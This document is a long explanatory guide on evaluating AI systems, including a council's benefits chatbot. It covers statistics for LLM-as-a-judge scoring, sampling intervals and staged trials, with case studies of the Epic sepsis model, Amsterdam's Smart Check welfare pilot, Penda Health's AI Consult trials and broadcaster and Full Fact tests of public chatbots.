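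In a group of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned confirmations or the basket, and the judge filed 113 of those under tone. None of the notes stopped a release, because the software that blocked faulty versions did not use the judge's scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, that software flagged nothing while people found 23 defects. The team studied a single product, but the mistake would be easy to repeat. If the council's rubric covered only accuracy and politeness, a judge might file a missing emergency number under "tone". The rubric needs a heading for every fault that matters and a box for anything else, and a person needs to read what the judge puts in that box.

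### Correcting the judge's count

The council checks its judge by comparing it with the officers on answers that both have marked. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it leaves alone. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and flags 156 of 1,000 live conversations chosen at random. The flagged rate is 15.6%, but it includes false alarms and leaves out the faults that the judge missed. A standard correction allows for both:

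true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.156 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.056 / 0.70 = 8%

Counting the conversations shows why this works.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Acceptable | 92 | 828 | 920 |
| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

More than half the flags are false alarms, even though the judge correctly passes 90% of acceptable answers, because acceptable answers far outnumber faulty ones. A manager who used the flagged rate as the error rate would report nearly twice the true figure.

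The correction adds uncertainty because the council knows the judge's accuracy only from a sample. If the specificity were 0.88, the same 156 flags would give a corrected rate of 5.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a 95% confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. With the judge's accuracy measured on 100 faulty and 100 acceptable answers, the council's interval runs from 0% to about 15%.

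Officers could do better without the judge. If they marked 200 randomly chosen live conversations and found 16 faults, they would get the same 8%, with an interval of about 5% to 13%. Lee and colleagues show that a judge improves on human marking mainly when it is very accurate and the true rate is near 50%. A council with a mediocre judge and a low fault rate meets neither condition. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough, though one was on an easier benchmark.

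The judge is more useful for finding faults than for counting them. Officers who read the 156 conversations it flagged will find 64 with faults, whereas 156 conversations chosen at random would contain about 12. If they also read a random 100 of the 844 it did not flag and find two more faults, they can estimate the total as 64 + (2% × 844), or about 81 in 1,000. This means reading 256 conversations, which takes about 13 hours, but they don't need to estimate the judge's accuracy.

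The correction can also fail completely. A judge with a specificity of 0.90 will flag about 10% of conversations even if none is faulty, so the corrected fault rate is negative when the judge flags fewer than 10%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. If the judge flags nothing, as the software in Singapore did, no formula can recover the number of faults.

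A judge's accuracy can also depend on which system wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scores judges by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, so a judge no better than guessing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. Using one model's calibration to compare the two can reverse the result and still give an interval that makes it look reliable. The council should check its judge separately on the chatbot's answers and the advisers', and again if the software firm changes the model.

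### How much a sample can show

A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST called recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored." It takes only a few minutes. Suppose the officers find faults in 30 of the 200 test answers, counting one answer per question. That is 15%, a worse result than the 18 faults in the earlier example. The Wilson method, which works better than simpler ones for small samples and low rates, gives this interval:

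(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.15, n is 200 and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval is about 10.7% to 20.6%, and a free online calculator will give the same figures. Its width depends mainly on the number of questions.

| Faults found | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 20 | 15% | 5.2% to 36.0% |
| 15 in 100 | 15% | 9.3% to 23.3% |
| 30 in 200 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |
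| 120 in 800 | 15% | 12.7% to 17.6% |

The council stops at 200 questions because using four times as many would only halve the width of the interval. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, not for careless marking or a test set that leaves out whole subjects.

NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes a system's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The Wilson interval describes performance on the wider population, and treats the 200 questions as a random sample from it. The council deliberately included many hard questions in its set, so the interval does not apply to live conversations.

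The uncertainty range for the live rate must account for each group's weight. In the earlier example, 18 faults in 200 answers gave an estimated live rate of 4.75%, and 1.4 points of that came from a single fault among the 50 routine questions. One more routine fault would have raised the estimate to 6.15%. Combining the uncertainty of all five groups gives a rough range of 1.5% to 8%. If the live rate matters most, the council should add routine questions to narrow this range.

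Under the first of the council's three claims, the chatbot may give at most 6 answers with serious or critical faults out of 150, which is 4%. If it gives exactly 6, the same arithmetic produces an interval of about 1.8% to 8.5%. To be reasonably sure that the rate on similar questions is below 4%, the council would have to find no more than one such answer. It can still use 6 as its pass mark if it accepts the risk that the true rate is higher, but it should not announce that a pass proves the rate is below 4%.

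### No failures, and repeated questions

If a chatbot failed 1% of the time, 300 separate cases would all pass about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So even if all 300 cases pass, the failure rate could still be about 1%. When every case passes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 3% for 100 cases and 0.3% for 1,000.

The cases must be independent for this to work, and repeated questions are not. If the chatbot answers one question about eviction correctly, it will probably do so again, so the second answer adds less information than a new question would. Statisticians express this as a within-question correlation, which is 0 when repeats are as informative as new questions and 1 when the answers to a question always get the same mark. The equivalent number of independent cases is:

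total answers / (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation)

Asking 50 questions ten times each gives 500 answers. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.6, those 500 answers carry about as much information as 78 independent cases (500 / (1 + 9 × 0.6)). Asking each question a thousand times would raise that number only to about 83.

The correlation varies with the task. NIST tested models on two sets of puzzles, one about simple tables and the other about logical arguments, and a group of the models averaged about 83% on each set. Their results on the table puzzles varied less between repeats of the same question, but more from one question to the next. Repeating questions would therefore add less on the table puzzles than on the logical ones, despite the similar averages. A council can roughly estimate the correlation in its own test by checking how often repeated answers to the same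 question receive different marks.

The council's second claim is based on 50 questions asked five times each. If none of the 250 answers has a critical fault, dividing 3 by 250 suggests an upper limit of 1.2% on the rate of critical faults. But if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.6, the 250 answers provide only about as much information as 74 independent answers, and the limit rises to about 4%. Repeating questions is still useful because it catches faults that appear only occasionally on a given question. To learn about urgent questions in general, the council should write more of them.

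### Faults that an average hides

Urgent questions make up 1% of the chatbot's live conversations. If the chatbot got all of them wrong and answered everything else correctly, it would still score 99% on live conversations, even though about 40 residents a month would get bad advice in an emergency. The hard gate in the second claim guards against this.

The university chatbot shows the same problem on a smaller scale. It averaged 1.24 out of 2 for correctness, but only 0.73 on scheduling questions. There were only five of these, so the figure is imprecise, but it is a good reason to write more of them.

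Differences between groups of residents are harder to measure, because each group supplies only part of the sample. Suppose 8 of 100 English answers and 5 of 20 Bengali ones contain faults. The rates are 8% and 25%, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 39 percentage points. The Bengali speakers may also have asked harder questions.

Asking both groups the same questions removes that second doubt. A Bengali speaker and an English speaker each write 60 questions in their own words from the same notes. The officers then look at the pairs in which only one answer is faulty. If the Bengali answer is faulty in nine of ten such pairs, language is a likely cause, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The officers can use the same count for the bias test in which only the resident's name or nationality changes.

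The council should choose which groups to compare before it looks at the results. If it compares 20 groups that don't really differ, using the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference. If it finds a gap it hadn't planned to look for, it should collect new answers from that group before accusing the supplier of bias.

### When a small sample is enough

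Sometimes a single answer is enough to act on. If the chatbot tells someone who has fled violence to come back on Monday, it has failed the second claim, and officers can delay the launch without marking the other 249 answers. Statistics are also unnecessary when a web page gives the wrong savings limit. Someone corrects the page, asks the chatbot the question again, and checks any other answers that use the limit.

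A small sample is also enough when the result is far from the pass mark. If 10 of the first 20 everyday answers have serious faults, the interval is about 30% to 70%, and even the low end is far above 4%. The council should decide in advance what result would be bad enough to stop the test early. It should not stop early for a good result, because a chatbot with serious faults in 10% of its answers has a 12% chance of answering 20 questions without a serious fault.

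Detecting a small difference in fault rates takes far more questions. If the chatbot makes serious faults in 8% of answers and the advisers in 4%, the council would need roughly 550 separate questions for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 150 each, a gap of six faults to nine, in either direction, could easily be due to chance. The senior manager can still use the pass mark as a rule, but missing it by one or two faults doesn't show that the chatbot is worse than the phone line.

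## Trying the system on real work before relying on it

A chatbot can pass the council's 200 questions and still fail in real use. The questions don't test whether residents misread answers, officers approve whatever the screen shows, or computers slow down on a busy morning. The council can introduce these conditions gradually, starting with a trial that cannot harm anyone. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues likewise place silent trials, pilots and staged rollouts before broad deployment. The costs below assume that staff cost £30 an hour and take three minutes to mark an answer.

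| Stage | What the council does | Cost | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | For two weeks, the chatbot answers 300 emailed questions while officers reply as usual without seeing its answers. Markers score both sets. | 30 hours, or £900 | A critical fault, or clearly more serious faults than in the officers' replies |
| Supervised pilot | For a month, the chatbot drafts 400 email replies and an officer checks each one before sending it. | 20 hours of checking, or £600, less any time saved on writing | Officers let serious faults through, or spend longer correcting drafts than they would writing replies |
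| Staged introduction | The chatbot appears for 5% of website visitors for a month, then 25%, then everyone. Staff read 200 conversations in each of the first two months. | 20 hours, or £600, plus a fully staffed phone line | A critical fault, or more than 8 serious faults in 200 conversations |
| Randomised comparison | 580 residents each work through a benefits problem, half with the chatbot and half with only the website and phone line. | 97 hours of interviews and £5 vouchers, or about £5,800 | Chatbot users are clearly less likely to name a correct next step |

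### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases and staff record its outputs, but nobody doing the work sees them. The trial shows how accurate the system is on the mix of cases that actually arrives, but not what people would do with the outputs. In the council's trial, residents also never see the chatbot's replies, so if it asks a resident how many hours she works, the conversation ends there. Markers should count these replies separately, not as faults.

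Staff also need a way to find the right answer without using the system. For an emailed question, an officer can look up the rules. For a tool that predicts illness or fraud, someone has to find out what happened afterwards, both in the cases the tool flagged and in a sample of those it did not. Checking only the flagged cases would reveal false alarms but not the cases the tool missed.

Hiding the outputs can itself do harm. In 2025 Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, ran an AI tool called AI Consult silently for about half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these clinicians' patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The tool had logged several of its most serious alerts, which the clinician could not see. Reviewers concluded that seeing and following these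 alerts might have prevented the lapse in care. An organisation should decide before a silent trial starts who will look at urgent outputs, how soon, and when that person may step in. The council's risk is smaller because an officer reads every email.

### Two versions of a sepsis predictor

Hospitals have good reason to try sepsis predictors on their own patients before relying on them. Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to many American hospitals, released one in 2018. It updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

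Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUROC of 0.63 across more than 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model raised alerts for 18% of the patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight people to find one case (Malcom, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

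The two AUROC figures differ mainly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. A prediction could therefore count as correct even if a doctor had already begun to treat the sepsis. Singh thought this definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong. Later studies elsewhere support the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of this model and got an AUROC of 0.65. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the review largely covered first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients.

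*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested that newer version, which Epic released in 2022. The test covered 227,091 patient visits from August 2023 to March 2025 at four health systems with nine hospitals in total. Each health system had first adjusted the model using its own past records. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the patients who developed sepsis (a sensitivity of 60%).

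| Updated Epic model, 2023–2025 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the analysis who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients without sepsis whom the model left alone (specificity) | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis (positive predictive value) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| False alarms per true case | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
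| Score that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The false alarms per true case come from the positive predictive value (PPV):

false alarms per true case = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Michigan had 6.7 false alarms per case (0.87 / 0.13). The system's AUROC was highest at MetroHealth, but it gave more false alarms per case there than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If a supplier quotes only an AUROC, a hospital can't tell how many false alarms its nurses will have to deal with.

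These figures count each patient once, but a patient's score can stay above the threshold for hours. When Wong and colleagues counted every high score separately, they found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

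The model also gave some patients no usable score. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count result yet. The Michigan study left out 30% of sepsis cases for this reason. The model flagged 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, were roughly right. But a hospital could not have used them to choose a threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital should also decide in advance how many false alarms it can handle. With a limit of five per true case, Michigan would have failed at 60% sensitivity and the other three would have passed.

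After the hospitals switched to the new version, they kept the old one running silently so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version did better at every hospital. However, its alerts were live, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The alerts could therefore have made some of the model's predictions come true. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this effect was small. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. The study also did not examine whether the new model saved lives, which a test of accuracy cannot show.

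### Amsterdam's supervised pilot

In a supervised pilot, the system's outputs enter real work, but a person checks each one before it takes effect. The pilot shows whether the system fits the job and saves time. Faults can stay hidden if staff correct them without reporting them, so the council should keep both the chatbot's draft and the reply the officer sent. A pilot of a few hundred cases is also too small to reveal rare failures.

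Amsterdam piloted a model called Smart Check in 2023 to choose which welfare applications to investigate, a choice caseworkers normally made. Investigations can involve bank records and home visits, and more than half found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations.

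The city took a lot of care. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, when the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigation, another investigated, and a third made the decision. Staff had training and written instructions to stop them from trusting the model too much. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, called for the experiment to end, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

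The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To measure bias, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the results using totals the city calculated for it.

| Who did the screening | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
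|---|---|
| Original model, no consequences for applicants | People without Dutch nationality (by 30%), people with a non-Western nationality (nearly twice as likely), men (by 14%) |
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Little difference between nationalities |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

To correct the original model, the city changed how much weight each past case carried in training. The bias by nationality almost disappeared, and the city began a pilot on live applications. In the pilot, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was supposed to flag fewer, and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot after nearly 1,600 applications.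 The project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Lighthouse Reports traces the extra investigations to the training data. More than half of the past cases in it merited investigation, but caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. The threshold was therefore too low, which the city could have fixed easily. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. For example, if the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 100 men and 122 women, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would appear about 11% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The decision to stop was still sound, because even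 a fair model isn't worth using if it causes more investigations without choosing cases better.

The city could have avoided some of the uncertainty. Running the model a second time on new applications, without acting on the results, might have exposed the reversed bias before it affected anyone. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. Pulitzer Center, however, describes a human reviewing the same applications. If caseworkers had screened a random third of the applications in the old way, the city could have made that comparison and might have learned whether it was right to go back to the caseworkers, who had their own bias against women and Dutch nationals.

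### Opening the service in stages

A staged introduction limits how many people a fault can reach. Suppose the chatbot would have 4,000 conversations a month if it were open to all visitors, and makes a critical fault once in 1,000 conversations on average. In a month at 5% of visitors, there is an 18% chance that the fault occurs at least once. The chance is 63% in a month at 25% of visitors and 98% in a month with all of them. A first month without faults is weak evidence of safety, but it does rule out frequent faults while few visitors are exposed. Staff have to read the conversations rather than wait for complaints. They should also be able to switch the chatbot off within minutes, without waiting for the supplier.

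Some faults that a small trial misses can also appear when more people use the system. When Penda's managers watched clinicians use AI Consult at every clinic, they found that it had slowed down badly because so many people were using it at once. This problem had not appeared in tests before launch. Engineers rebuilt parts of the software and brought the average response time below three seconds.

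Comparing the months before and after each step is a poor way to measure benefit. If the council opens the chatbot to everyone in April, when benefit rates change, calls to the phone line may rise whether or not the chatbot works. Early results can also understate what a tool will do once people are used to it. In AI Consult's first month at Penda, clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, which could easily have been due to chance. Over the next seven weeks, after repairs and coaching, they made 13% fewer.

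### Randomised trials at Penda

Korom and colleagues could measure these differences because Penda had chosen at random which clinicians got the tool. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, including in ways that nobody thought to record. Penda has now taken part in two such studies of AI Consult, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has since been replaced. The tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice or red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge.

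| | First study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Size | About 40,000 visits, 106 clinicians, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians, 16 clinics |
| Main measure | Errors that doctors found in visit notes | Treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or unresolved symptoms |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Failure in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without |

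In the first study, 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The reductions meant about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

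OpenAI funded the study, employs several of its authors, chose the doctors who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much this could have biased the results. A separate weakness is that the doctors judged care only from the notes. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. The doctors also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29.

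*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the later trial, which measured what happened to patients. Its authors included Penda staff but no OpenAI staff. Reviewers again preferred the notes written with the tool, but the difference in treatment failure was not statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). Michigan Public (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics: at the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it.

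The trial makes a large benefit or harm to patients unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect it, because treatment failures are so rare in primary care. The team decided not to extend the trial. The tool itself cost about four US cents per patient, so a clinic could reasonably keep it for the better notes, as long as it does not tell patients they will recover sooner.

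Randomising clinicians instead of patients also makes a trial less able to detect an effect, because visits to the same clinician tend to be alike. Under the formula used for repeated test questions, with about 400 visits per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, 40,000 visits would give as much information as about 8,000 independent ones.

The council can assign individual residents to use the chatbot or not, and it has a more common outcome to measure. Its third claim is that residents who use the chatbot know what to do next. If 80% of one group and 70% of the other name a correct next step, the council would need about 290 residents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing website visitors who choose to use the chatbot with those who don't could be misleading, because those who choose it may be more confident to begin with. The council could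 instead show the chatbot to a random half of visitors. But if only 30% of that half used it, a 10-point benefit to users would become a 3-point difference between the halves, and the council would need about 11 times as many people. Inviting residents to a session and giving each a problem to solve would cost less, though they may try harder than they would at home.

### Over-reliance, ignored alerts and workarounds

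A trial measures the system together with the people who use it, so the same software can do well in one office and badly in another. Penda tracked ignored alerts by counting visits that ended with a red warning still in place. The tool also ran silently for clinicians who didn't see its warnings, so Penda could count how many of their visits would have ended that way. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the warnings were making little difference. Managers then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% for clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed near 40% for the rest.

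Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the tool's warnings came too late to act on. Any clinic could detect this by comparing the time of each note with the time of the prescription. Council staff might paste only half of a resident's email into the chatbot, or approve all their drafts at once at the end of the day. Timestamps can reveal the bulk approvals, but someone probably has to sit beside the staff to notice that they are pasting only part of an email.

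Clinicians are sometimes right to ignore an alert. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28% of cases. These clinicians apparently ignored a lot of good advice, although they had seen the patients and the experts had only the records.

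During its supervised pilot, the council can measure over-reliance, meaning how often officers accept wrong advice, by planting 20 faulty drafts among the 400 real ones. Counting ignored alerts does not reveal this. The council should tell officers that planted drafts will appear, but not which ones, and a supervisor must stop any that officers approve from reaching residents. If officers catch 12 of the 20, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. That would be a reason not to rely on officers as the main safeguard. The supervisor should also record how often officers make correct drafts worse. Repeating the exercise after three months would show whether officers have become less careful.

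People may also lose skills that the tool replaces, or gain some from it. Among clinicians at Penda who could see the tool's warnings, the share of visits in which its first assessment included a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign of learning, but the clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that avoided red warnings. A manager could check which explanation is right by switching the tool to silent for a week and asking doctors who do not know about the change to rate the visits.

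### When the product changes every month

Suppliers and busy managers often object that the product will have changed by the time a trial's results arrive. The Penda trial partly supports this objection. It finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results were published almost a year later, on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Agweyu and colleagues describe the results as a benchmark for their time and not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

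Most of that delay came after the clinics had finished collecting data. Enrolment took 12 weeks. An organisation testing for its own use does not have to wait for a journal to publish the results. Emory gathered the 54,420 visits for its sepsis study in two months, and the council's silent trial takes two weeks. Waiting for somebody else's study can take far longer. Epic released its updated sepsis model in 2022, and the first large outside test across several health systems appeared in February 2026.

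The council also does not need to repeat every stage for every change. When the software firm offers a new model, staff can run it silently beside the old one for a week and mark both models' answers to the same questions. They need a new supervised pilot or randomised comparison only if the change affects what people do, for example if the chatbot starts filling in forms. Findings about people's behaviour may also still hold after the model changes. If officers approve faulty drafts because they are short of time, a better model will produce fewer faulty drafts but will not give the officers more time to check them.

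If the product changes during a randomised comparison, staff should record the date and look at the results before and after it separately. The comparison is still fair, because both groups are observed over the same weeks, but the combined result describes a mixture of two versions. The council can avoid this by requiring in its contract that the version stay fixed during the trial. If the supplier refuses to keep a version unchanged even for a month, the council could leave the chatbot switched off for a random 5% of visitors after launch and keep comparing what residents do with and without it, whichever version is running.

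## Testing public chatbots from outside the company

Residents who want to know about council tax reduction may ask ChatGPT or Gemini instead of the council's chatbot. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that more than half of the 4,189 UK adults surveyed by the consumer group Which? in September 2025 said they used AI to search the web. The council has no contract for these public chatbots and no logs from them, so it can only type in questions and judge the answers. Broadcasters, fact-checkers and consumer groups have the same limited access, but they know their subjects well, and some have found faults that a purely technical tester would probably have missed.

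### The broadcasters' study

In December 2024 the BBC put questions about the news to four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) and found significant faults in about half of the answers. It then repeated the test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the results from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages.

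The BBC and the EBU drew 30 core questions from audiences' searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". They did not select for difficulty. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put all 30 to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, using the default settings and a new chat for each question. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The Finnish broadcaster Yle tested in both Finnish and Swedish, which brought the total to 23 sets of answers, containing 2,760 answers in all. After refusals, technical failures and absences among the raters, 2,709 remained.

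The raters were 271 journalists, who did not see the assistants' names. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, context and added opinions (which the study calls editorialisation). An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that later events would not count against it.

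They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of any size in 81%. The accuracy and context rows in this table come from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Answers with a significant issue, May–June 2025 | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% |
| Factual accuracy, not counting misquotation | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% |
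| Too little context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% |

Gemini's high figure in the top row reflects poor sourcing rather than more factual errors. It often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to anything, or gave no source at all, and an answer with no direct link counted as a significant issue even if everything in it was true. Gemini made slightly fewer factual errors than the others, and with misquotations included, all four were between 18% and 22%. Without Gemini, the overall figure falls from 45% to about 34%.

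A different set of 30 questions could also have given a much higher or lower figure than 45%. For example, 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, detailed figures and disputed opinions.

The journalists' knowledge is most visible in the individual errors they caught. Perplexity told the Czech radio broadcaster ČRo that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law does not regulate it. Gemini told the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, although the new law covered only their sale and supply. Both answers would look plausible to someone who did not know the law. Other errors were easier to spot. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the pope and, in the same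 answer, that he had died on 21 April.

Some journalists reported that this kind of checking could take several hours for a single answer, partly because they had to follow unhelpful links. The council can estimate three minutes an answer only because its officers already have a card with the correct answer and the rule behind it.

### From 51% to 37%

The BBC took part in both rounds, so it could compare its results. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 37% of 237 answers in May and June 2025. The 95% confidence interval for this 14-point fall is about 6 to 22 points if every answer is independent. But each question went to four assistants, so answers to the same question may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the interval would be about 4 to 24 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

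It is harder to say how much the assistants themselves improved. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones. If the paid versions were better, the comparison understates the improvement. But the second set of questions had to be ready further in advance because 22 broadcasters had to coordinate, so it probably contained fewer developing stories, which would have made it easier.

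The improvement was also uneven. The share of answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds.

The EBU does not appear to have published a later round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a news report from July, still gives the October 2025 figures. Those figures describe products that have since changed, so they are not a sound basis for choosing an assistant today.

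### The same questions every day

News questions go out of date within weeks, which makes it hard to repeat them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, chose questions that it could keep asking. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is the first in a planned series of reports. Staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria:

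- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and fairly represent the evidence
- transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty
- timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when it may not be
- consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the wording changes
- civic responsibility: whether answers about democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation

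The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive ones. More worryingly, they sometimes presented outdated policies, figures and other information as current, including on matters that affect people's rights and entitlements. Several also gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving coherent answers.

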